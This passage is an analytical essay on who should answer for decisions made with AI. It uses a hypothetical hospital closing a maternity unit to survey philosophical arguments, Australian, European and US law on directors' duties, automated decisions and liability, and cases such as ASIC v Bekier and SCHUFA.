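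Justifying a decision supports human responsibility only if the people affected can reject the first answer, point out a mistake or ask for a change, and whoever replies has to stand by what they say. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots create a problem here, because statements and promises always create commitments towards particular people. Suppose an AI tells a pregnant woman that an ambulance will always be within 20 minutes of her home. She may rely on this, but the AI cannot buy an ambulance, so the hospital has to treat the promise as its own.

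An AI might still explain the closure better than the chair. It could answer residents' questions at any hour. Boards often write down their reasons after the vote, and members may have voted the same way for different reasons. The AI may serve the parents well if they mainly want to understand what happened, but if they show that the travel times were wrong, they need someone who can reopen the decision.

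The person who answers must also understand the grounds for the decision. Buddeberg points out that if nobody understands how an AI reached a result, a human intermediary cannot justify it and can at best explain why people used the AI. This seems right when the output is the only reason available. Suppose the unit closes because its safety score fell to 68, below the limit of 70, and nobody knows what lowered the score. The chair could defend the model's record, but she could not tell people in a remote village why their longer drive was acceptable.

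If the model had instead identified a series of injuries on nights without a specialist, the chair could have checked the records and given this as her own reason. She would not have needed to know how the model found the pattern. The duty to give reasons therefore allows an AI to make a decision, as long as a person can defend its grounds and has the power to change it.

### Duties that come with an office

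The town entrusted five people with judging what is best for the hospital. According to the argument from office, they accepted that trust and may not pass it on without permission, even to someone more capable. Similarly, parents who chose a friend as their children's guardian would object if the friend handed the children to a better-qualified stranger.

Susienka's main examples are doctors, who have duties of care to their own patients, and judges, who owe justice and respect to the defendants in their courtrooms. In these cases everyone knows who is responsible. The problem, as she sees it, is that the responsible person has stopped doing what the role requires.

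This argument does require a person to make the decision. A chair who only explained the model's choices would not be doing the job the town gave her. But the requirement depends on the terms of the office. Boards already delegate work to auditors and surveyors, and the people who appoint a board could allow it to delegate more, within legal limits. Many might be willing to allow this. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI.

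Susienka also has a reason for caution that does not depend on the terms of appointment. People who regularly apply a rule have to face its consequences, so they keep asking whether it is a good one. A judge who has to pass a harsh sentence may conclude that the law should change. A board member who has to choose between safety and access may ask why the district can't have both, and press the government for money. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Susienka fears that people who hand over such choices will lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society.

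This is plausible, but she offers no measurements, and the harm would come from a general habit of delegating rather than from any one decision. The argument is a good reason for a board to keep making some difficult decisions, but a weaker one for having a person choose where ambulances wait each night.

### Sanctions and something to lose

People tend to be more careful when they could lose something by being careless. An AI has no salary or freedom to lose, so the threat of punishment cannot work on it as it does on people. Sanctions can therefore encourage care only if they fall on someone who can lose something. List quotes Sparrow's argument that nobody can punish an autonomous weapon, and that it would be unfair to hold an officer entirely responsible for actions the officer did not control.

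Suppose checking the winter road data would cost the hospital £20,000 and reduce the chance of a fatal delay from 5% to 1%. If the hospital had to pay £1 million in compensation for such a death, the check would save it an average of £40,000 in compensation, so even a hospital that cared only about money would carry it out. If the hospital could avoid paying by blaming the model, it would have no financial reason to do the check.

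The calculation is the same whether the board or the model closed the unit, so sanctions do not require a person to make the decision. They need to fall on someone who can reduce the risk. Fining a duty manager who cannot change the model would be unfair and useless.

One could reply that companies cannot feel pain either, yet fines affect them. List describes a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring whether the most advanced robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. An AI with its own insurance fund could compensate the parents. But a fine on that fund would encourage care mainly by worrying whoever had to refill it, much as a fine on a company works through its owners and managers.

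A better objection is that developers can correct an AI without punishing it, for example by retraining it on the cases it got wrong. This may well work better than any punishment. But someone still has to pay for the retraining, and liability gives them a reason to.

### Recognition respect and a right to a human decision

Susienka's central argument applies even if the AI is always right, someone explains its decisions and every victim receives compensation. It relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect in 1977, the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. Her argument has three main premises:

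- People deserve recognition respect when someone makes a decision that goes to the core of their lives, such as a life sentence or the refusal of life-saving treatment.
- This respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person while understanding what it will do to that person's life.
- An AI cannot bear this weight, and a person who merely reports the AI's conclusion does not.

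She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She would let public debate settle which ones, but expects them to concern people's liberty, health and relationships.

Two patients might both be correctly refused the same treatment. One hears it from a doctor who has studied the case and made the decision, the other from an assistant reading from a screen. On Susienka's view, the second patient has been wronged. A kinder assistant would not be enough for Susienka, because delivering the news kindly does not mean that anyone has taken responsibility for the judgment.

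She overstates her objection that an AI judges people by statistics about others like them when she says that probability gives no information about an individual case. The patient does learn something from the liver scan's one-in-three chance of cancer, and human doctors also learn from similar patients. Her argument doesn't need the claim, because someone still has to decide what this patient should do about the risk.

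A more serious difficulty is that humans may make more mistakes than AI. Suppose human panels make a grave mistake in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and an AI in 10. Giving everyone a human decision would then cause ten more such mistakes, and the people harmed might say that respecting them meant avoiding those mistakes. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for instance because human judges had treated them unfairly. A patient or a defendant could waive the right in this way, but the residents of a district cannot each do so, because they all share one maternity unit.

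Other scholars disagree about whether the right exists. Susienka counts the legal scholar Aziz Huq among its advocates, but in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) Huq finds no general justification for it and prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. John Tasioulas is closer to Susienka. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he holds that the way people reach a decision can matter as well as the result. Giving a patient an accurate estimate from a machine and a doctor who decides what to do with it may satisfy both concerns.

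Susienka thinks this would work only if the doctor actually made the decision. She doubts that human approval usually meets that condition, because approvers face pressure to agree with the AI and may end up as moral crumple zones. Recognition respect therefore requires a person to make the decision, or at least to examine the AI's judgment and endorse it before it takes effect, and an explanation afterwards is not enough.

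The argument seems stronger for an obstetrician deciding whether to transfer a particular woman than for the hospital board's vote. Susienka's judges and doctors deal with people they can identify, while the board sets a policy for thousands, including some who are not yet born. Members can listen to women who are due to give birth this winter, but they cannot consider what closure will mean for every future mother.

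### Whether responsibility gaps are a problem

Much of the concern about these questions is that AI will leave nobody responsible. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates such a gap. He disagrees with pessimists who want to stop using AI systems because of the gap and with optimists who want to bridge it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps could occur, without ruling them out. An engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is to blame if it injures someone, just as a hospital is to blame if it adopts a learning system carelessly. So is anyone who acts recklessly or maliciously. A gap in blame could therefore arise only when everyone had taken proper care. Königs challenges those who believe in gaps to describe behaviour that would deserve blame with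 an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

That is hard to do, because an undetectable flaw in an ordinary machine also excuses people who took proper care. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that AI responsibility gaps reduce to one of two familiar problems, either that many people each contributed to the harm or that it is unclear whether a group can itself be responsible.

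Even if nobody deserves blame, the people affected by a decision may deserve an explanation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) suggests that a lack of blame may do little harm in some areas, and treats answerability as a separate idea. Königs likewise distinguishes blame from a moral duty to compensate. So even if it matters little that nobody can be blamed, most of the case for answerability still holds.

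In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps may even be welcome. In a tragic choice, moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something important undone. The hospital may face one, since a baby could die on the road if the unit closes or in the unit if it stays open. Danaher says people can cope by persuading themselves that the choice is not tragic, handing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Handing it to another person moves the burden to them, while handing it to a machine could reduce the burden, but only if people accept that some of the responsibility disappears too.

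Danaher and Susienka both think that grave decisions weigh on the people who make them. Danaher sees this burden as a drawback that machines might reduce, while Susienka thinks that bearing it is part of respecting those affected. Who is right may depend on whether the burden does any good. A dispatcher with one ambulance and two equally urgent calls has seconds to choose, and feeling guilty won't help either caller. The board has months, and a member's discomfort may prompt them to ask about a shared night rota. In both cases, the hospital can spare decision-makers guilt and still explain the choice to the families.

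### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks people can owe an answer for harm they caused without being at fault. He discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver blamelessly runs over a child. Kiener thinks it would be wrong for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the family an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

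Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are strictly answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He argues that reasons still apply after people fail to act on them. A parent who has good reason to take the children to the beach today but can't has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had reason to avoid hitting the child. Now that he has failed, the next best thing includes answering to the family. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, disagree because they think people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgment. Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive proof.

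His account, applied to AI, makes many people answerable instead of none. The developers, testers, managers and board members may all have contributed to the baby's death, and all had some duty to guard against such harm. Each is answerable, and one person's answerability doesn't reduce another's, although those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to respond.

If the board votes 3 to 2 for closure, each vote in favour was necessary, so all three members clearly contributed. If it votes 5 to 0, no single vote was necessary or sufficient, which fits neither of the two main patterns of causation that Kiener analyses. But he also holds that the presence of other contributors does not excuse anyone. This suggests that all five must answer, even though nobody is responsible for either vote under Naumov and Tao's test. A member who could not have changed the result may therefore still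 owe the parents an explanation.

The difficulty now is that too many people are answerable. The parents cannot question all of them, and singling one out would be arbitrary. Kiener proposes that someone take responsibility by declaring that they will answer for the harm. This permits the parents to turn to that person, so singling them out is no longer unfair. Kiener (2025) develops both strict answerability and taking responsibility at book length.

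He compares taking responsibility to making a promise. Both create obligations through words alone and can meet an important need of the recipient. Whoever volunteers to take responsibility must have been involved in developing or using the AI, because a stranger's offer could seem irrelevant or even insulting. They can declare their responsibility before or after the harm.

People cannot take on blame in the same way. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that blame implies fault, so whether commanders deserve it depends on how careful they were, even if they agreed to accept it. Similarly, agreeing to meet every family harmed by a late ambulance does not make the hospital's medical director at fault for the delay.

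A hospital can make answering to families after a death a condition of the job for whoever has the power to suspend the system, and should not rely on someone volunteering. Without that power, a person could be taking responsibility in name only. Kiener's version of taking responsibility is more demanding, because it can include duties to apologise, look after the people harmed and prevent a repetition. It does not require the medical director to have made the decision.

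### Holding the human-AI group responsible

The parents may also want the hospital itself to accept responsibility. Storrs-Fox discusses the British infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service (NHS) gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many individuals were to blame, but each person's share of the blame may have been small compared with the harm. He holds that the organisations were culpable too. The prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the NHS.

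A hospital becomes a mixed group of humans and AI if AI systems fill some of its posts. Storrs-Fox argues that such a group can still understand moral matters through its human members. But it is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing it about. If a model closed the unit with no human involvement, the hospital might not be culpable for the closure. Blaming the human members as a separate group may not work either. Storrs-Fox compares them to a company's left-handed employees, who do not form a group with its own goals and actions.

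A hospital that tried to avoid blame under this condition by removing people from its decisions could still be culpable for giving the model its power, because its members would have used their moral judgment in that earlier choice. Storrs-Fox's own answer is that organisations must put people in the right places. He leaves open which places those are, but his argument requires people to have some part in the decision, beyond explaining it afterwards.

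Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, doubt that the usual ideas of collective responsibility suit groups that mix humans and AI. Most accounts require all members to know they belong to the group, to intend the outcome together and to contribute to it. An AI may contribute without meeting the other two conditions. Lyreskog and colleagues would concentrate on what people owe each other from now on. For example, the medical director might owe it to a remote village to keep an ambulance nearby every night. This is a sensible way to prevent another death, but the parents can also reasonably ask about the one that has already happened.

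### When the AI is known to be more accurate

Now suppose the AI has forecast the effects of 200 earlier closures, and its forecasts were clearly better than those of the boards involved. The case for human responsibility still applies, but its consequences are different for a routine decision than for the closure.

| Reason for human responsibility | Placing ambulances each night | Closing the unit |
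|---|---|---|
| AI is not a moral agent | The medical director answers for the system. | The board answers for the closure. |
| Affected people can demand reasons | The director explains late arrivals and can suspend the system. | The chair explains why the longer drive is acceptable, and the board can reopen the decision. |
| Members hold an office | The board may delegate the task. | The members vote themselves, unless those who appointed them agree otherwise. |
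| Sanctions encourage care | The hospital compensates people for harm. | The hospital compensates people for harm. |
| People deserve recognition respect | Someone meets the family after a serious delay. | Members hear residents before the vote and endorse the decision themselves. |

Greater accuracy is a strong reason to let the AI decide about the ambulances. For the closure, the members should normally accept the AI's forecast but weigh safety against access themselves, because the AI's record does not cover that choice.

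Board members may reject the AI's forecast if they know something that it leaves out, such as a plan to cut the number of ambulances. Wanting humans to make the decision is not a good enough reason to ignore the forecast. Suppose the AI predicts that closing the unit would prevent two deaths over ten years. The board may still keep the unit open to preserve access, but it must be able to defend that choice to the families of people who might have lived.

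After careful thought, residents might one day also prefer an AI's way of weighing safety against access to the board's. The town could then change the board's terms of office, let the AI decide, and name a person who would explain its decisions and could suspend them. This would satisfy the arguments from reasons, office and sanctions. Susienka would still see a loss, because nobody would have borne the moral weight of the closure before it happened. The residents would have to decide how many preventable deaths they would accept to avoid that loss.

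## What the law requires of the people who decide

Even if residents wanted an AI to choose for them, the law would limit how much the hospital board could delegate to it. No single statute covers AI in collective decisions. Company law gives directors a duty to understand what they approve, while European data protection law and the EU's AI Act give people the power to intervene in a machine's output. Other rules determine who must compensate victims. A board member can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

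### The Star Entertainment case

Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that *ASIC v Bekier* was the first case in which an Australian court discussed how boards use AI. But the outcome did not depend on AI. The chief executive at the centre of the case had resigned eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

Australia's companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment. Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings high-spending gamblers to casinos. It accounted for about A$5.9 billion of Star's turnover in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity an exclusive gaming room and kept dealing with it despite reports of criminal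 links. Star also let customers gamble with money drawn on China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and sent its bank misleading statements that disguised the practice.

In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that two executives had breached their duty of care and diligence. Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had not dealt properly with a report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls, the risks from Suncity or the card problem. Paula Martin, the general counsel, had failed to inform the board properly about Suncity and had been involved in misleading the bank. Hanrahan (2026), in *ASIC and The Star*, counts four of the seven alleged breaches as proven against Bekier and all three against Martin. Two other executives had admitted breaches before the trial.

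The case failed against the seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not manage the company. Wilson, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026), in *Directors’ duties*, explain that these directors were entitled to rely on management to tell them about significant problems, and that management had misinformed them about some matters. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment) [2026] FCA 756*, later wrote that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds, and that clearing them did not endorse how the board had worked. The result also depended on what ASIC had chosen to allege.

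Bekier received an A$700,000 penalty and a six-year ban from managing companies, and Martin received an A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). Both appealed in July 2026 (ASIC, *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*, 2026).

If the hospital board owed the same duty, its members would be in much the same position as Star's non-executives. If the managers knew that ambulances ran late in January and kept it out of the board paper, they would face liability, while members who had no reason to suspect anything could probably defend their reliance on the paper. But a director loses that protection once they know, or with ordinary care should know, facts that make reliance unsafe. If the nurse had told the meeting about a woman who gave birth at the roadside, all five members would have had a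 reason to ask for the January figures.

### What Justice Lee said about AI summaries

The remarks on AI arose from an argument about board papers. As Sharry and colleagues recount, Star's directors said they could not reasonably be expected to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when some critical papers arrived minutes before it began. Justice Lee had some sympathy with the complaint about volume. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, quotes his description of the modern board pack as "an electronic publishing project". But he rejected the excuse, relying on *ASIC v Healey*, a 2011 case in which another judge had held that because a board can control the information it receives, its members cannot use the volume as an excuse.

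The judge thought AI might help with the overload if boards used it in a principled and transparent way. The official summary of the judgment, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* reproduces, says that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace human judgment". Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) lists the limits he placed on its use. Directors must receive papers they can digest without an AI summary. A summary does not replace careful reading and questioning, and directors cannot hand ethical judgement to a machine. Boards should adopt a formal policy on AI instead of quietly tolerating its use.

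Because the outcome did not depend on these remarks, they do not bind later courts. The court did not decide whether any Star director was liable for reading an AI summary. The duty behind the remarks is much better established. Sharry and colleagues describe it as personal and non-delegable, meaning each board member must meet it and cannot pass it to a colleague, let alone to software.

Maddocks suggests that the remark about ethical judgement partly reflects how badly current models reason. That is a poor basis for a legal rule, because models keep improving. The rule also holds without it, since a director who hands the decision to a very capable friend has still failed to make it.

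The remarks do not settle how much of a 200-page paper a member must personally read. Reading all of it may be unrealistic, and reading only the summary is clearly risky. Justice Lee's preferred remedy is a shorter paper. The hospital board could send the managers' paper back and ask for 20 pages that set out the options, the doubtful figures and what would change the conclusion. Members could then read every page and use the AI to check the paper against the raw records.

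### When a director relies on AI

The most detailed treatment of the law so far is by another judge, the Chief Justice of New South Wales. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026) examines the provisions that normally protect Australian directors who trusted someone else or made an honest mistake.

| Protection | What it covers | The difficulty with AI |
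|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Directors may give a task to someone they reasonably believe to be reliable and competent. | They can delegate only to a person. |
| Reliance on advice | Directors may rely in good faith on an employee, expert or fellow director, after assessing the advice independently. | The adviser must be a person, and the AI's reasoning may be impossible to assess. |
| Business judgment | The law accepts a decision that an informed director, with no personal interest in it, rationally believed was best for the company. | A director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation may not have made a judgement at all. |

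The last protection, the business judgment rule, exists because courts do not want to punish directors for every decision that turns out badly. Montagnani and Passador (2026) point out that the rule is meant for human judgements made under uncertainty, and they think boards can no longer take it for granted that a human made the judgement. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that the rule would cover a director who just followed an AI. The Star case supports him indirectly. Bekier tried to use the rule and failed because, as Wilson and colleagues explain, he had never consciously considered some of the key matters. A board member who approves a recommendation without thinking about it has the same problem.

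Most directors will encounter AI indirectly, through a manager's paper. Suppose the hospital's finance manager asks an AI for the risk estimate and passes it on under their own name. The manager is a person, so the members seem to be protected. Bell asks whether believing that the manager is competent must now include believing that they are competent at using AI. He also asks whether merely forwarding an AI's answer amounts to delegation to AI, which the law does not protect. He leaves both questions open because they may come before him in court. He suggests that boards require management to state whether it used AI in a paper, how it checked the output and whether it considers the result reliable.

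Bell's worry about assessing AI advice seems right when the AI gives only a score. It is less convincing when the AI points to evidence that members can check themselves, such as the records of injuries on nights without a specialist.

However, Bell cites two scholars, Patrick O'Malley and Andrew Godwin, who think directors may increasingly need AI to show that they were properly informed. An accountant who could have uncovered the miscounted transfers in one evening, but did not try, might struggle to explain why. Directors can meet both expectations by using AI to gather information and making the decision themselves. Banning AI may therefore not be the safer course for a board.

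Other countries start from similar principles. British law explicitly requires directors to exercise independent judgement. Press Portal's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) explains that South African directors may not replace their own discretion with AI advice or an "AI Director", and that the country's courts were already saying in 1980 that directors should not accept information blindly. Langenbucher's *AI Judgment Rule(s)* (2024) holds that board members must own their decisions and supervise any task they delegate.

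### Following ChatGPT's advice

In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* (2026), a court dealt with company directors who had acted on an AI's advice. The company, Lanmar, was a Canberra engineering and consulting firm with three equal shareholders. Two of its directors, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, thought the third, Drew Landes, was not doing a fair share of the work. The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that they asked ChatGPT how to force Landes out, and that ChatGPT treated the problem as a matter of employment law.

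That was the wrong area of law. An employer can put an underperforming employee through a disciplinary process, but Landes was a fellow director who controlled a third of the company. The court found that the two directors had acted oppressively towards a shareholder, a wrong under the Corporations Act, and ordered a sale of the company. Sladen Legal's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* presents the case as an example of how not to use AI. A similar mistake can happen at the hospital's search stage, when an AI is given the wrong question and answers it without detecting the error.

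In an American case from March 2026, a chief executive had good advice but followed an AI's instead. The South Korean games company Krafton had bought a studio for US$500 million, plus up to US$250 million more if its games sold well. When success looked likely, the chief executive wanted to avoid the second payment. According to Bell, the company's lawyers warned that dismissing the studio's leaders would not remove the obligation and could lead to a lawsuit. The chief executive then consulted ChatGPT, followed almost all of its recommendations and later deleted the conversations. QLS Proctor's *The price of ‘free’ legal advice* (2026) reports that the Delaware court found Krafton had breached the agreement by firing the studio's leadership.

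Both courts applied existing law, one the rules on oppression and the other the rules on contracts, and neither excused anyone because the advice came from an AI. Krafton's AI outputs were not privileged, meaning that the company could not withhold them from the court as it could its lawyers' advice, and they became evidence at the trial. A hospital manager who asks an AI for the strongest case for closure should expect the parents' lawyer to read the request if the closure is challenged in court.

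### Why directors have to be human

An AI cannot be a company director in Australia, because the Corporations Act reserves the post for "an individual who is at least 18". Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires every director to be a natural person.

The usual reason is that directors have duties, and someone must be answerable if those duties are broken. A court can order Bekier to pay A$700,000 and ban him from being a director for six years. Justice Lee wrote that such penalties serve mainly to deter the offender and others in similar positions. A six-year ban would not deter an AI, and its developer could offer the next version under a new name.

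The law can accept a director that is not human. Britain allows one company to be a director of another, provided that at least one director is a natural person. A company can own property, be sued and pay damages because the law treats it as a person, and no AI has that status. Legal personhood also matters when somebody controls a board from outside. Australian law can hold such a "shadow director" to a director's duties, and a company can be one. Bell concludes that an AI cannot, at least for now. He asks why an AI with the same influence should escape those duties, but also whether the company that sold the system or the one that used it would pay if the AI were bound by them.

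For this reason, most AI "directors" are actually observers or advisers. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, but Vital could only observe, not vote. In 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales gave its board an AI adviser called Alice Ing. Both could influence a meeting without holding any legal office.

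### SKAI, the UAE's adviser and Diella

Kazakhstan went further with SKAI, the AI on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund built SKAI on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and says that it analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Ospanov's *AI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board of directors* describes it as an independent director appointed by the fund's sole shareholder. SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, chaired by Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records that the board considered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year.

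SKAI's legal position is less clear than its title suggests. When Samruk-Kazyna appointed it, Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allowed only individuals to sit on a board. A later draft document for a share listing, published by the Hong Kong exchange HKEX, describes SKAI as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis". The *Board of Directors* page of the fund's 2025 annual report still lists SKAI beside the human members.

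SKAI's vote matters more for its effect on close decisions than for its novelty. The Hong Kong document describes a board of six people and SKAI. If the votes count equally, SKAI decides whenever the people split 3 to 3. The annual report lists seven people, including one who joined in April 2026. On that board, SKAI could turn a 4 to 3 majority into a tie, and the rules on ties would determine the outcome. In either case, a court that later declared SKAI's vote invalid could undo the board's decision. The hospital board could avoid this risk by publishing the AI's view alongside the result without counting it as a vote.

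The United Arab Emirates chose roughly that arrangement. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government* says that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has since gone into use across the federal boards. An adviser without a vote does not call the validity of decisions into question. But the system could still hold considerable authority in practice because it advises every board, and an error in it could reach all of them at once.

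In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would oversee public procurement and keep it free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, rather than making Diella a minister in the ordinary sense, so the constitutional duty stayed with a person. Responsibility is clearer here than in SKAI's case, because Albanians know whom to question about a bad contract. How useful an answer Rama could give them depends on how much of the system's work anyone in the government can see.

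### Li's artificial fiduciaries

Some scholars want the law to change. *Artificial Fiduciaries* (Zhaoyi Li, Washington and Lee Law Review, 2024) proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors alongside human ones. A fiduciary is someone who must act loyally in another's interests, as a director must for a company. Companies appoint independent directors to monitor management, but managers often help choose them, so directors who want to keep their seats may be reluctant to challenge those managers. An AI has no career to protect and no friendships with managers. It can also read everything it is given, which Star's directors said they could not do.

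This addresses a weakness at the hospital, where a member who depends on the managers for both information and reappointment may hesitate to call their figures misleading. An AI would not hesitate in this way unless someone had designed it to.

That exception is the main difficulty. An AI has no interests of its own that would lead it to betray the company, but its developer and whoever writes its instructions do. If the managers choose the system, they are again choosing their own supervisor. Somebody also has to define the goal. Bell asks whether the "best interests of the company" would mean returns to shareholders alone or broader considerations. At the hospital, this is the familiar choice between safety and access.

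Critics of AI directors had made a more general complaint before Li wrote. Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche, whom Bell cites, describe a "tech nirvana fallacy", in which people compare today's flawed directors with a perfect machine that does not exist. The warning is fair, but it is also a mistake to compare AI with a human director who reads every page with an open mind, because such directors are rare.

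It is harder for Li to show what calling an AI director a "fiduciary" would add. If the AI breached its duty, an insurer, the developer or the company would have to pay, and the law could impose that obligation on them directly without giving the AI a board seat. An adviser that the board chooses itself can also provide most of what Li wants from an AI director, such as constant scrutiny of management.

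### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law gives rights to the people affected by a decision, whereas company law focuses on those who make it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

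In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by letting a model do the work, having an employee press the button and saying that a person decided. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

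The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the agency would not have to give one and the lender, which would have to explain its decision, could not say how the score was produced.

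This is close to the distinction between final say and real authority. The lender had the final say, but the court looked at what actually determined the outcome. The judgment did not set a percentage of cases above which following a score becomes unlawful. But an organisation whose staff almost never depart from a score has a weak claim that its staff make the decisions.

Closing the maternity unit would probably fall outside Article 22, because the board would be deciding about a service and not about an identified person. Article 22 could apply if the hospital kept the unit open for low-risk births and used an AI to score each woman. If midwives almost always sent women above a certain score to the larger hospital, a woman who wanted to give birth locally could argue that the score effectively determined where she could do so, and demand a review by someone with the power to change the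 outcome. The SCHUFA ruling concerned contracts and an outside agency, so a court would have to extend its reasoning, but that reasoning fits this case well.

In a later ruling, from February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. For the pregnant woman, this would mean being told which facts about her raised the score.

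### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 mostly comes into play once someone objects. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to put a capable person in place beforehand. It applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and it requires their developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
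- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what makes approval effective, but neither article limits how many cases one person may be asked to oversee in an hour. An overseer with 40 urgent recommendations to review may never use the stop button. For some biometric systems that identify people at a distance, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

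The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for them, but not advice to a board about closing a unit. The AI that sends out the hospital's ambulances would therefore very likely need trained overseers. The result is odd because only the ambulance system clearly falls under the strict rules, even though closing a unit is much harder to reverse than placing an ambulance. Lawmakers wrote the list around systems that act on individuals, and a board's deliberations do not fit that description.

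The Act also exempts some systems on the list if they only do preparatory work for a human assessment and do not materially influence its outcome. Systems that profile individuals are not exempt. Anyone relying on this exemption should be cautious, because SCHUFA also argued that it only prepared the decision.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, contains later dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency dispatch, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

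### Who has to pay

A power to intervene is of little use to parents whose baby has already died. They need to know whom they can sue, and the defendant will probably argue that nobody told the AI to do what it did.

California has removed that defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The parents must still prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the death, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was also at fault.

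So the law rejects one version of the responsibility gap but leaves room for another. A Californian hospital could not defend itself by saying that the system, not the hospital, chose where to put the ambulance, but it could say that it had tested the system in winter conditions and that no reasonable check would have revealed the fault. This rule seems sensible because it gives the hospital a reason to test the system.

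A federal court in New York reached a similar position without any special statute. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case in which officials had ChatGPT classify items with short yes-or-no answers and used the results without meaningful human review. When the government blamed errors in the output, the court replied that a party "cannot escape liability" by "scapegoating ChatGPT", the tool it had chosen.

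In Europe, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, including Article 22. A revised Product Liability Directive also treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets people injured by a defective product claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and it covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. This could allow the parents to claim from the company that built the ambulance system even if the hospital had done everything properly.

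### The rules applied to the hospital

No real hospital would face all of these rules at once, because they come from different places. Applied to the same invented one, they would divide the work like this:

| Rule | Who it falls on | What it assigns |
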